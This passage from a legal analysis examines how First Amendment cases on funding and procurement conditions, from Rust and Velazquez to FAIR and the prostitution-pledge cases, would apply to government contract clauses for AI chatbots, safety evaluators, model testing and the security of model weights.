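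He also thought that clients had no realistic alternative to the funded lawyer. A patient in *Rust* could keep her subsidised family-planning care and get abortion counselling elsewhere, but a welfare claimant whose case raised a constitutional issue lost the funded lawyer altogether and was unlikely to find another. Kennedy would not let Congress avoid these problems by calling the restriction a definition of its program, because that would reduce the First Amendment to "a simple semantic exercise".

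Scalia, dissenting, called the two cases indistinguishable. If a doctor's confidential advice to a patient was government speech, he wrote, it was hard to imagine subsidised speech that was not. Doctors have professional duties to their patients just as lawyers do to their clients. The program paid for neither challenges to welfare laws nor defences of them, so in his view it did not discriminate by viewpoint. He found no precedent for a rule against distorting a medium of expression, and he denied that the courts had been distorted, because they decide only the issues that parties bring to them. Fewer challenges would reach them, but he saw no constitutional problem in that. He argued, as Rehnquist had about poor patients, that a claimant without a lawyer was no worse off than if Congress had never funded legal aid. Organisations could also set up affiliates to bring the forbidden cases.

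Scalia was probably right that the label "government speech" does not separate the cases, because the doctors also looked like private professionals. A better distinction is that Congress had paid for lawyers to make claims against the government and then protected its own laws from some of those claims. Kennedy returned to this point several times, and it makes *Velazquez* narrower than a general ban on distorting professional work.

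### Filters on library computers

Two years later, the Court showed how narrow that reach could be. The Children's Internet Protection Act required public libraries that took federal subsidies for internet access to install filters against obscene images and child pornography, and against a wider range of sexual images when minors used the computers. The filters also blocked some harmless pages, but an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn the filter off.

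In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), six justices upheld the law, but no single opinion had a majority. Rehnquist, writing for four of them, relied on *Rust*, reasoning that Congress could insist that its money serve the purposes it had authorised, and that a library could still offer unfiltered access without federal help. He distinguished *Velazquez* because legal aid lawyers oppose the government as part of their job and librarians do not. Kennedy and Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result in separate opinions, and both gave weight to how easily adults could get around the filters.

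Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, objecting among other things that a library that took the subsidy for one computer had to filter all of them. That requirement makes the law look more like the ban on editorials than the clinic rules, and Rehnquist's opinion did little to explain the difference.

The decision would help an agency that paid for chatbots in public libraries and required them to refuse requests for instructions on making weapons. The agency's position would be weaker if adults had no way to get an answer that the chatbot had wrongly withheld.

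### An agency's chatbot and an independent evaluator

The government-speech argument is strongest for a chatbot that answers the public in an agency's name. The farm-loan agency could require its chatbot to explain the eligibility rules as the agency reads them, encourage farmers to apply, and decline to discuss elections. Users would take the answers as the agency's and blame it for bad ones. The vendor would be transmitting information about the government's own program, which is how the Court later described the doctors in *Rust*. The vendor could still sell other customers a model that criticizes farm loans.

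On this argument, the agency may choose what its own chatbot says, whether or not chatbot outputs in general are speech. It may therefore refuse a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, and it can use the test clause to check for this before delivery.

The argument weakens as the connection to an agency's message loosens. In *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022), the Supreme Court decided whether a message was the government's by considering the history of that kind of expression, who the public would think was speaking, and how far the government had shaped the message. Boston had let private groups raise flags outside its city hall with almost no review, so the Court held that the flags were not government speech. A general AI assistant that agency staff use to summarise documents is a harder case than the farm-loan chatbot, because its drafts convey nothing to the public until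 an official adopts them. The agency would do better to argue that it is choosing a tool for its own staff. The federal "unbiased AI" purchasing rules raise this difficulty because they cover models with many uses.

A public university that gave students a chatbot for exploring political ideas would have an even weaker argument, because the program would resemble the student activity fund. An agency could not use any version of the argument to dictate what the vendor's consumer product says.

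An independent safety evaluator's findings are not the government's message, even when the government pays for them. Suppose a science agency pays a nonprofit laboratory to test whether frontier models can help people make chemical weapons, and to publish the results under the laboratory's name. Under *Rust*, the agency may choose this topic without also funding a study of AI and unemployment, and it may require a particular test method. But the findings are useful to the public because the laboratory reaches them itself, much as a lawyer's argument is useful to a judge because the other side did not write it.

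The agency could avoid some of this by hiring a contractor to test models for internal use. It would then be buying advice and could decide what to announce. It would still take a legal risk if it required the contractor to sign a conclusion the contractor rejects, because *Rust* relied on the fact that no doctor had to endorse a view he or she rejected.

Evaluators are most like the lawyers in *Velazquez* when they test the government's own AI systems. Both then have jobs that set them against the government, and readers of a published evaluation, like judges, usually can't tell what the author had to leave out. The comparison is weaker when evaluators test a private company's model. In either case, evaluators have no client who loses all help when they withdraw, and they are not part of the court system, whose independence clearly mattered to Kennedy. A judge who reads *Velazquez* as Rehnquist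 did in 2003 might limit it to lawyers.

### Agency approval before publication

The review clause forbids a funded researcher to publish findings that "could help someone cause serious harm" without the agency's written approval. An agency would defend the clause under *Rust* by saying it had chosen to fund research with a controlled release. But the clause covers "any manuscript", including one about work another funder paid for. *Rust* upheld limits on a funded program, not on everything the recipient does. The agency could fix this defect by confining the clause to findings from the funded project.

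Four months after *Rust*, trial judge Harold Greene considered a clause much like that narrower version in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991). The National Institutes of Health had offered two institutions about $1.5 million each for five years of research on an artificial heart. The clause required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings, and it let a government contracting officer block publication. Stanford objected, and the government gave the contract to another university.

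Greene held that the clause was a prior restraint, a rule that lets government stop speech before publication. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. The government conceded that it could not impose this one on scientists whose work it did not fund, so the case depended on whether funding the research made the restraint constitutional. Greene gave two reasons why it did not.

Greene's first reason was that the clause applied to the researchers at all times. A clinic doctor could discuss abortion on her own time, but a Stanford researcher needed permission to discuss the project's preliminary findings even then. Greene also doubted that anyone could tell which of the lead researcher's knowledge came from the project and which came from his almost twenty years of work on artificial hearts.

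Greene's second reason was the exception for universities in *Rust*. The clause let the officer block findings that might threaten public health or have "adverse effects" on the agency. Greene asked who would decide whether a conclusion was wrong, how likely a threat had to be, and whether harm to the agency's reputation would count. A careful university would publish only what the officer had cleared. Greene ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

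The decision is the closest precedent for the review clause, but it is one trial judge's ruling that other courts need not follow. The government could attack its first reason by arguing that it paid for the findings and was controlling only those. The reply is that a researcher barred from reporting a finding cannot report it anywhere, whereas a doctor can give the same advice outside the funded program. The second reason is stronger against the review clause, whose wording is at least as vague as Stanford's. Almost any study of how people trick chatbots into harmful answers "could help someone" do harm. *Finley* does not answer this objection, because it dealt with how an agency selects recipients, not with what they may publish afterwards. A company or a nonprofit laboratory would find the university exception harder to use.

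The government might have better facts in an AI case. Greene saw little danger to the public from reports on a device when only twenty would exist. A reliable method for getting weapon instructions out of a widely used model could spread to thousands of people in a day. An agency worried about this should specify the dangerous details it wants withheld, let a scientist make the decision, and set a short deadline. Asking for advance notice and a chance to comment, without a veto, would be safer still.

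Even a careful clause may deter some applicants. Stanford University checks proposed research agreements for secrecy terms, and its checklist includes whether the sponsor would have a right to review work before publication. A researcher who depends on a public computing program may find it harder to refuse such terms.

*Velazquez* supports this challenge less. A researcher could argue that agency approval distorts scientific publishing because readers would not know whether a paper was complete. But a clause that covers dangerous details in every paper, regardless of its conclusions, does not protect the government from criticism.

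### A ban on findings that embarrass the government

Suppose the agency rewrites the clause to let the recipient publish anything except "findings critical of the Government's use or oversight of AI". A laboratory could then report that a federal benefits chatbot works well, but not that it wrongly turns away disabled applicants. This is viewpoint discrimination, and nobody could defend it as protection against dangerous information.

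The agency's only serious defence would be that it had defined its program as research that supports federal AI policy. This defence would work if the agency had openly hired a public relations firm to promote the policy. It would probably fail for a laboratory that presents its work as independent, because Congress cannot avoid *Velazquez* by redescribing a restriction as the scope of a program. O'Connor's warning in *Finley* about penalties on disfavoured viewpoints would also count against this defence, as would the university exception in *Rust* if the laboratory belongs to a university.

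Scalia's dissent in *Velazquez* would not help the agency much either. He defended the legal aid restriction partly because it excluded both sides of the argument, and this clause excludes only one. His opinion in *Finley* would help more, because he argued that government could favour some viewpoints when awarding arts grants, but only Justice Clarence Thomas joined it.

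## 1986 to 2023: What changes when the government is a buyer

Under a 1977 federal statute, agencies use procurement contracts mainly to acquire goods or services for the government's own use, and grants mainly to support work that serves a public purpose. The farm-loan agency buys a chatbot because it needs farmers' questions answered, while a science agency that funds a safety evaluator may never use the findings itself.

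A buyer also has to specify what it wants. The farm-loan agency can't sensibly order a chatbot without deciding how often it may be wrong and which questions it must refuse to answer. If Congress imposed the same standards on every chatbot sold nationwide, it would be regulating, and would have to justify the effect on private customers. Courts give the government more leeway as a buyer than as a regulator, though most of the cases defining that leeway involve people who do government work rather than products the government buys.

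### Background checks at a space laboratory

NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, but the California Institute of Technology runs it under a contract and employs everyone there. In 2007, NASA changed the contract to require the background check that federal civil servants already underwent. One form asked whether employees had used illegal drugs in the past year and, if so, whether they had received treatment. Another asked their references for any "adverse information" about matters such as their finances and mental stability. Twenty-eight employees sued, claiming a constitutional right to keep such information private.

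The contractor's staff lost in the Supreme Court's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011), with no justice dissenting. Justice Samuel Alito assumed, without deciding, that the privacy right they claimed existed. He reasoned that the government has much more latitude when it manages its own operations "as proprietor" than when it regulates citizens. The government did not have to show that its questions were necessary or the least intrusive way to get the information. It made no difference that the staff worked for a contractor, because they did the same work as civil servants. Alito also relied on a privacy statute that limited what the government could disclose.

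*Nelson* was not a speech case, and it concerned people with long-term access to a federal facility. It therefore directly supports a contract term requiring checks on a vendor's engineers who can log in to an agency's systems, but gives weaker support to a term covering engineers without that access.

### A trash hauler and a tow-truck owner

When a government buyer punishes a contractor for speaking, courts use a test first developed for public employees, known as *Pickering* balancing. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for writing to a newspaper to criticise how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him after weighing his interest, as a citizen, in speaking about public matters against the board's interest, as an employer, in running its schools efficiently.

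Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, as a contractor rather than an employee, and his contract renewed automatically each year. At meetings and in local newspapers, he criticised the county's three commissioners over landfill rates, among other things, and accused them of breaking the state's open-meetings law, which a consent decree later bore out. In 1991, the commissioners voted two to one to end his contract. He sued the two who had voted to end it, claiming retaliation for his criticism.

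In *Board of County Commissioners, Wabaunsee County, Kansas v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Umbehr, a county contractor. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor extended Pickering balancing to contractors and told judges to defer to the government's reasonable view of its interests as a buyer. Umbehr, supported by the federal government, had wanted something close to strict scrutiny for retaliation against a contractor's political views. The county had argued that it should be free to drop a contractor for any reason, partly because it does not supervise a contractor's daily work and so needs someone it trusts. O'Connor noted that under the county's rule, a worker's free speech rights would depend on whether state law called the arrangement employment or a contract for services.

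The burden of proof shifts during such a case. Umbehr first had to show that the commissioners acted because of his speech on a matter of public concern, and proof that he had criticised them beforehand was not enough. The commissioners could then win by showing either that they would probably have ended the contract anyway, given what they knew at the time, or that the county's interests as a buyer outweighed his interest in speaking. If he won, a court setting the remedy could consider that he had since signed new contracts with five of the six cities he used to serve.

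An AI vendor would have to make the same showing. If its chief executive criticises the farm-loan agency's use of AI and the agency cancels the chatbot a month later, the timing is suspicious but doesn't prove the claim. An official's email complaining about the criticism would make the vendor's case much stronger. The agency would still win if it had already decided to cancel because the chatbot kept giving made-up eligibility rules. A federal judge considered Pickering balancing in Anthropic's 2026 suit over its Pentagon contract.

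*O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Umbehr*, concerned political loyalty. O'Hare had been on the Illinois city's list of towing companies since 1965. The mayor's campaign asked O'Hare's owner, John Gratzianna, for a contribution. He refused and put up posters for the mayor's opponent, and the city removed the company from the list.

Justice Anthony Kennedy held that the company had a valid claim if these allegations were true. When government drops a contractor purely for political affiliation, judges ask whether affiliation is an appropriate requirement for the work instead of balancing interests. It is hard to see how affiliation could be an appropriate requirement for towing cars. If the case also involves particular statements, judges apply Pickering balancing. Kennedy added that officials may keep a reliable supplier or try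 a new one without holding a competition, as long as their reasons are not a pretext.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented in both cases. He thought detailed purchasing laws already dealt with favouritism better than the First Amendment could. He also pointed out that a contractor is usually a corporation, which rarely depends on one contract the way an employee depends on a job. That describes a large AI company fairly well. Kennedy answered that some employees can easily find other work too, and that the Court did not want judges measuring how far government dominates each market.

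Both decisions concern punishment for what a contractor has said or whom it has supported. A clause that every vendor must accept raises a different problem, because it can silence people before they speak. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court considered a law that barred most federal employees from taking pay for speeches and articles, and it demanded a stronger justification than it would have for a single dismissal. A vendor could cite that case against a clause restricting what all contractors say about AI, but the case would not help a vendor whose model failed an accuracy test.

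### Bidders with no existing contract

Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Umbehr* expressly left open whether a bidder with no existing relationship with the government has the same protection as Umbehr, who was already a contractor. This matters for AI because many agencies are buying it for the first time, and the bidders may have no existing relationship with them.

The appeals courts have disagreed about whether *Umbehr* protects new bidders. In the Third Circuit's *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999), a Pennsylvania marketing firm said that a regional development commission had rejected its proposal because it had worked for politicians whom a board member opposed. The firm had done earlier jobs for the commission, including promoting seat belts in 1985 and Olympic cycling trials in 1992. The majority did not count these separate jobs as a continuing relationship, and it declined to extend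 *Umbehr* to new bidders without guidance from the Supreme Court. It also gave an independent procedural reason for its decision, which weakens the ruling as precedent. Judge Jane Roth dissented, noting that the Supreme Court already protected people who apply for public jobs.

Two of the three Fifth Circuit judges in *Oscar Renda Contracting, Inc. v. City of Lubbock* (2006) accepted Roth's argument. Renda had offered to build storm drains for at least $2.2 million less than anyone else. City officials worried that the company was "lawsuit happy" because it had sued a water district in El Paso, partly for retaliating against its speech. The city council voted four to three to give the work to the next-lowest bidder. The court let Renda's suit proceed even though the company had never worked for Lubbock. In 2008, the Eighth Circuit decided an intermediate case. An Arkansas city had rejected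 the lowest bid from a company it had hired before, and the court treated the rejection like O'Hare's removal from the towing list. Miller Nash's *Potential First Amendment Protections for Disgruntled Bidders* lists trial courts in Arizona and Puerto Rico that have followed the Fifth Circuit.

The Fifth Circuit has the better view. Sindermann could bring his claim even though he had no right to his teaching job, so a bidder should be able to bring one without a right to a contract. But a new bidder will usually find retaliation harder to prove, because an agency can point to price, experience and many other reasons for choosing someone else.

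### Vaccines and the power to write a contract term

A federal agency also needs statutory authority for a contract term, and a vendor can challenge that authority without raising the First Amendment. Judges generally prefer to decide the statutory question first, since the answer may make a constitutional ruling unnecessary.

The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" that he considers necessary to carry it out. In September 2021, President Joe Biden used it to order that most new and renewed federal service contracts include a clause requiring contractors to follow Covid-19 guidance. The guidance required vaccination, with limited exceptions, for employees who worked on a covered contract or shared a workplace with someone who did. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and so make contracting cheaper. Federal contractors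 employed about a fifth of American workers.

Several states sued. In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), Judge Britt Grant, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, accepted that agencies may set "specific, output-related standards" for what they buy. But she found nothing in the procurement statutes that let every agency base every purchase on the health of a contractor's workforce. An agency may include restrictive terms only as far as its needs require or another law authorises. Every extra requirement shuts out some bidders, which works against the open competition the statutes require. Grant also thought Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to grant a power of such economic and political significance.

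The Sixth Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023) reached the same result. The government had relied on the Act's opening statement that its purpose is an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. The court held that a statement of purpose does not by itself give the president any power. It also noted that presidents first used the Act for modest purposes, such as sharing government cars and replacing flags after Hawaii became a state. Morrison Foerster's *Sixth Circuit Follows Suit in Affirming Preliminary Injunction* (2023) says the Fifth Circuit took the same side.

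The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* in April 2023 and upheld the mandate. It held that the demand for clear authorisation does not apply to presidential actions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Vax Mandate Orders Muddy President's Procurement Act Authority*, it also cited older rulings from the Fourth and D.C. Circuits, under which a presidential policy must be reasonably related to the Act's purpose. The D.C. Circuit has applied that test generously. In 2003, it upheld an order that made contractors post notices about employees' labour rights, despite a fairly obvious argument that it might raise the government's costs.

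Biden withdrew the mandate in May 2023, and in December the Ninth Circuit vacated its opinion because the dispute was over. The opinion is no longer binding, but the older D.C. Circuit cases remain, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the contractor mandate. A president who required every federal contractor to follow AI safety rules throughout its business would have a reasonable case under the D.C. Circuit's test and a poor one in the Sixth or Eleventh Circuit.

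The same dispute affects forced disclosure. The Eleventh Circuit relied on *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court found that Congress had not been concerned with the public disclosure of trade secrets or confidential business information when it passed the Procurement Act. A vendor could cite *Chrysler* against a government-wide version of the publication clause that rested on the Procurement Act alone.

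### When a state's purchasing becomes regulation

The federal Procurement Act doesn't govern purchases by states and cities, but Scalia noted in his 1996 dissent that all 50 states have their own competitive-bidding laws. Unlike federal agencies, states are also limited by preemption, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. A state can't always avoid preemption by putting its rule in a purchasing policy.

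In the 1980s, Wisconsin refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. Each ban lasted three years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the National Labor Relations Act preempted the policy. Congress had given a federal board the job of enforcing that law, and Wisconsin was adding a punishment of its own. The state was not acting like an ordinary buyer, because the ban applied even when the violations had nothing to do with what it was buying.

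Massachusetts won a labour case seven years later. Its water authority was cleaning up Boston Harbor under court-ordered deadlines, and strikes could have delayed the work. The authority's construction manager negotiated an agreement in which unions promised not to strike, and the authority required every contractor on the project to accept it. In *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*, the Supreme Court again ruled unanimously, this time upholding the state's requirement. The Court reasoned that a private developer might want the same agreement, and that this one covered a single project that the authority had to finish.

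Massachusetts was less successful when it tried to influence a foreign government. A 1996 law restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them as events required. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the federal law preempted the state law, even though Massachusetts had acted through its purchasing. The state law covered more companies than the federal one and left the president less to bargain with.

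A vendor claiming preemption has to identify a federal law that conflicts with the state's term. If Congress barred states from regulating the safety of AI models, a state could probably still test a chatbot it was buying for its own benefits office, as a private customer would, unless Congress had also covered purchases. If the state refused to buy from any company whose consumer products failed its tests, it would be in much the same position as Wisconsin. The whole-company clause therefore carries a risk of preemption that the test clause mostly avoids. Cases about contractors' promises not to boycott Israel raise the separate question of when a purchasing rule reaches speech outside the contract.

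### Testing the purchased model

The test clause sets an output-related standard, the kind the Eleventh Circuit distinguished from the vaccine mandate. It also doesn't penalise anyone for past speech, so a vendor that publicly calls the tests foolish can still win the contract if its model passes them.

A vendor bidding for a federal contract would therefore probably object first that the tests are "unduly restrictive of competition", a standard ground for challenging a specification. It should object before bids are due, because an objection raised after losing is usually too late. The agency would then have to connect the tests to its needs.

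An agency buying a farm-loan chatbot could easily justify testing whether it invents eligibility rules. Testing whether it will help someone turn fertiliser into a bomb is also defensible, since members of the public will use it, including some who buy fertiliser. If the chatbot can only answer questions and cannot run programs, the agency would have more trouble justifying a test of whether the underlying model can break into computer networks on its own. A small vendor might be unable to afford that test, and the agency would be excluding it over a danger the chatbot does not pose. The same test would make sense for a coding assistant with access to the agency's network.

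The agency can avoid most of this trouble by recording which risk in the planned use each test in Attachment A addresses. The record would also help if the vendor later alleged retaliation. If an agency adds a difficult test a week after a likely bidder criticises the agency, and cannot explain why, the bidder can argue that the test is a pretext. The record helps less if the bidder has direct evidence of retaliation, such as an email in which an official proposes the test to exclude that bidder.

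If the president required the same tests in every federal AI contract, a vendor could also raise the objection from the vaccine cases. But the order would still concern a product's features, so the president would have considerable latitude even under the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits' reasoning. The order would be easier to defend if agencies could choose the tests that suited each purchase.

### Securing the purchased model

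The security clause is also tied to the product, though it governs the vendor's conduct as well as the model's. That alone does not make it improper, since the Eleventh Circuit accepted that contract terms sometimes change a contractor's internal operations. An agency has an obvious interest in stopping intruders from reading what farmers type into a chatbot or altering it to give them false advice.

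It also has stronger statutory support than the vaccine mandate had. Federal information-security law requires agencies to protect systems that contractors operate for them. Grant also cited a 2018 supply-chain law as an example of Congress giving explicit authority when it wants a policy carried out through purchasing. She described the law as letting agencies refuse firms that fail certain cybersecurity qualifications. If Attachment B requires background checks for staff who can reach the agency's data, *Nelson* supports that requirement.

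The phrase "including its weights" is the harder part. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so those weights can't be kept secret. If Attachment B requires secrecy, the clause excludes all of these models, and their vendors would object first that it restricts competition unnecessarily. The agency might reply that an attacker who has the weights can practise tricking the chatbot in private. That is a concern for a model that handles sensitive records, but much less so for a chatbot that explains public loan rules. For the loan chatbot, the agency could require the vendor to protect the copy it runs for the agency against tampering, without requiring it to keep the weights secret.

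A vendor that wants to publish its weights could also argue that the security clause restricts its speech. This is the best First Amendment argument against the clause, but probably not a strong one, because weights are hard to defend as speech under the Third Circuit's 2026 test. If the vendor met that test, the agency would have to explain why this particular purchase needs secrecy, which the statutory objection would already have required.

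Many vendors run one model for all their customers, so securing the agency's copy may protect private customers as well. The agency isn't regulating those customers' purchases, since the vendor could meet the clause by running a separate copy for the agency. But a separate copy would not satisfy a requirement to keep the weights secret. Every copy has the same weights, so the vendor would have to guard them all, including those it runs only for private customers. Requiring only tamper protection would therefore also keep the clause closer to what the agency is buying.

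## 2006 to 2022: Conditions that reach beyond the funded work

A rule that keeps a purchased model's weights secret affects the vendor's private customers only as a side effect, but the whole-company clause affects them by design because it covers models the agency will never use. The pledge clause also reaches past the contract, because a company that states a belief on its website is speaking to everyone. A 2006 case about military recruiters and a 2013 case about prostitution mainly determine whether a condition may reach that far.

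### Military recruiters at law schools

The U.S. military excluded openly gay people under its "don't ask, don't tell" policy. Many law schools had rules against helping employers who discriminated this way, so they restricted military recruiters, for example by making them hold interviews on the undergraduate campus. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment. In its final form, it took certain federal funds away from a whole university if any part of the university gave military recruiters less access to students than it gave any other employer. This applied even if the school held every employer to the same anti-discrimination rule.

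An association of law schools and professors sued in 2003, arguing that the law made schools choose between federal money and their freedom to decide whether to spread or host a recruiter's message. The Third Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006), usually called *FAIR*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the law regulated what schools had to do, not what they could say. They had to let recruiters in, but they could still put up signs beside the interview room or help students organise a protest. The schools noted that they also had to send e-mails for recruiters, such as a notice that the Army would meet students in Room 123 at 11 a.m. Roberts accepted that the First Amendment applies to compelled statements of fact as well as opinion. But a school had to send such notices only if it sent them for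 other employers, and the law did not dictate the wording. He called this compelled speech incidental to a rule about conduct, and said it was very different from making a school endorse a pledge or motto.

The schools also argued that turning recruiters away was itself expression. Roberts replied that someone who saw a recruiter interviewing across campus could not tell whether the law school disapproved of the military or had run out of rooms. Only the school's explanation gave the act a message. If an explanation were enough, he wrote, a person could turn a refusal to pay income tax into protected speech by announcing that it was a protest. FindLaw's *A Different Take on the Supreme Court's Recent Decision* agrees with the result but faults Roberts for ignoring how complicated the line between speech and conduct can be.

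Roberts found that the rule did not violate the schools' free speech rights. That settled the funding question, because government may make funding conditional on anything it could constitutionally require directly. The Court therefore did not need to rely on Congress's power to spend money, as SCOTUSblog's *Early Thoughts on Rumsfeld v. FAIR (Commentary)* noted at the time.

Roberts went further in one sentence of the opinion, writing that the Solomon Amendment would be unconstitutional if Congress could not impose it directly. Taken literally, that would give government no more control over speech it pays for than over any other speech. *Rust* would then be wrong, since Congress could hardly forbid every doctor in the country to discuss abortion. But Roberts added that he did not have to decide when a funding condition goes too far, and he took up that question seven years later.

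### What would replace the power to raise armies

The principle in *FAIR* helps the government only if it has some power to impose the requirement directly. Nobody disputed that Congress could regulate campus recruiting under its power to raise and support armies. Roberts added that judges defer to Congress most in military matters, and that they defer just as much when Congress sets a funding condition instead of giving an order.

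An AI safety rule would usually need a different source of power, most likely Congress's power over interstate commerce, since companies sell access to AI models across the country. The military powers might also support rules for models that the armed forces use. States have general authority to protect public safety, subject to preemption. Under *FAIR*, it matters only whether Congress could pass the direct rule, not whether it ever has.

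Courts defer less to Congress when it uses its commerce power than when it legislates on military matters. *Understanding the Scope of Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that this makes little difference, because most of Roberts's opinion applies ordinary First Amendment rules and the Supreme Court has since relied on it in cases unrelated to the military.

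That seems right for a rule that governs only conduct. The military purpose mattered more in Roberts's alternative argument. There he assumed that excluding recruiters was expressive and still upheld the law under a form of intermediate scrutiny. The Third Circuit had faulted the government for producing no evidence that the law was necessary, but Roberts left that judgment to Congress and thought it sufficient that equal access made recruiting more effective. If a court found that an AI testing rule burdened expression, it might well demand evidence that the tests reduce a real danger.

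### A required policy against prostitution

In 2003, Congress created a program to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, which has since paid private organisations billions of dollars to do much of the work. Recipients could not use the money to promote or advocate prostitution. To qualify, they also had to have a policy "explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking" and state in their award documents that they opposed both. Congress exempted the World Health Organization, United Nations agencies and two other international bodies from the policy requirement.

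Several American groups, whose work included promoting safer sex in India, wanted to stay neutral on prostitution. They feared that denouncing it would offend some host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes, and that they would have to censor privately funded discussions at conferences. They accepted the limit on how they spent federal money and challenged only the requirement to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

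The groups won by six votes to two in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Roberts, again writing for the majority, reasoned that Congress plainly could not directly order organisations to oppose prostitution, so the requirement could survive only as a condition on spending. He wrote that Congress may define the limits of a program by specifying what it wants to pay for, as it had in *Rust*, but may not use its money to regulate speech outside the program, as it had when it barred publicly funded stations from airing editorials.

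The policy requirement regulated speech outside the program. The government conceded that the spending limit alone kept federal money from being used to promote prostitution, so the policy requirement had to have some further effect. It made groups profess a belief, and a group that does so when spending federal money cannot then claim to be neutral "on its own time and dime". Roberts concluded that the condition defined the recipient as well as the program.

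The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) read the decision to mean that government may not control speech outside a federal program. That reading is slightly too broad. Under *FAIR*, a condition may reach outside the program if the government could impose the same rule directly, and it could directly impose some rules that affect speech. A judge should therefore first ask whether the government could impose the condition directly. Whether the condition stays inside the program matters only if the government could not.

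Roberts admitted that the line between conditions inside a program and those outside it is "hardly clear", partly because Congress can write the disputed condition into its description of the program. Blocher, in *New Problems for Subsidized Speech*, finds the distinction appealing but thinks it has some of the same problems as public forum analysis, the rules on when private speakers may use government property. Rhodes (2013), writing in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, would treat the distinction as a useful tool and look to the First Amendment itself for the limits.

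Roberts, drawing on *Velazquez*, wrote that Congress cannot escape the First Amendment by redescribing a condition as part of its program. An agency that buys a farm-loan chatbot, for example, might describe its program as building a responsible AI industry, which would bring every model the vendor makes inside the program. A judge would probably look at what the money buys, which is one chatbot.

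### Why affiliates did not solve the problem

While the case was under way, the government issued guidelines that let recipients work with affiliates that had not adopted the policy. Officials would consider whether the two organisations were legally separate and had their own staff, records, premises and signs. The government said a group could therefore adopt the policy, take the money and let an affiliate express a different view, or it could refuse the money, keep expressing its own view and set up an affiliate to adopt the policy and run the funded program.

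A similar arrangement had saved the limit on lobbying by charities in 1983, but Roberts explained why it could not save a requirement to profess a belief. If the affiliate is clearly a separate organisation, its statements do not express the recipient's views. If the public identifies it with the recipient, the recipient can contradict its pledge through the affiliate only "at the price of evident hypocrisy".

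The government also argued that federal money would free a group's private funds for promoting prostitution. Roberts found no evidence that the grants would replace private money instead of paying for new work. He added that if this argument were enough, the case about station editorials would have been decided the other way.

### Scalia's objection

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, saw the policy requirement as a way to choose suitable partners. The government takes sides all the time, he wrote, and may hire people who share its aims. It need not ask the "American Gourmet Society" to run a healthy-eating campaign, even if the society has nothing against healthy food. He thought relevance was the proper test, so Congress could insist that its partners believe in eliminating prostitution, which was one of the program's goals. He saw no First Amendment reason to distinguish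 speech inside a program from speech outside it.

Scalia also denied that anyone was being forced to speak, because a group could refuse the money. He thought it naive to ask for proof that grants free up private funds. He warned that if the government could not demand a relevant commitment, it also could not choose between applicants on relevant ideological grounds, which it often does.

Roberts replied that the case was not about enlisting people who already agreed with the government. The policy requirement applied throughout the grant, and officials could end the funding of a group that broke it. The government had also said that it wanted recipients to adopt its stance. Roberts's reply does not fully answer Scalia, because an agency that picks only groups that already agree with it may end up with nearly the same partners. But a group chosen for its existing views can change its mind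 or disagree in public without breaking the terms of its grant, which matters to an organisation that depends on the money.

Scalia wrote that his principle would not let the government exclude a company from bidding on defence contracts for refusing to denounce prostitution, since that belief would have nothing to do with the work. Elsewhere in his dissent, however, he doubted that a condition on a minor program violates the First Amendment, even if the condition is irrelevant.

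### Foreign affiliates

After 2013, the policy requirement still applied to foreign organisations, including affiliates of the American groups that had won. The American groups argued that some of these affiliates shared their names and logos, so the public would attribute the affiliates' pledges to them.

The American groups lost by five votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that separately incorporated affiliates are legally separate organisations. He added that the American groups had chosen their affiliates freely and could publicly disclaim the pledge. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the majority should have considered the rights of the American groups, which were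 themselves speaking through affiliates that the public clearly identified with them.

Under the ruling, an AI developer based and operating abroad could not use the First Amendment to resist the pledge clause, though an American vendor could. If an agency gave a research grant to an American company's separately incorporated laboratory in London, it could require the laboratory to make the pledge. It is less clear that the agency could require the American company, in the company's own contract, to get the pledge from the laboratory. Such a term would compel the company to act, and Kavanaugh stressed that nobody had compelled the American groups to do anything.

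### A promise not to boycott Israel

*FAIR* became harder to apply when states began asking contractors to promise not to boycott Israel. A 2017 Arkansas law required companies seeking public contracts to certify that they were not boycotting Israel and would not do so during the contract. The law exempted contracts worth less than $1,000 and companies whose price was at least 20% below that of the cheapest company willing to certify.

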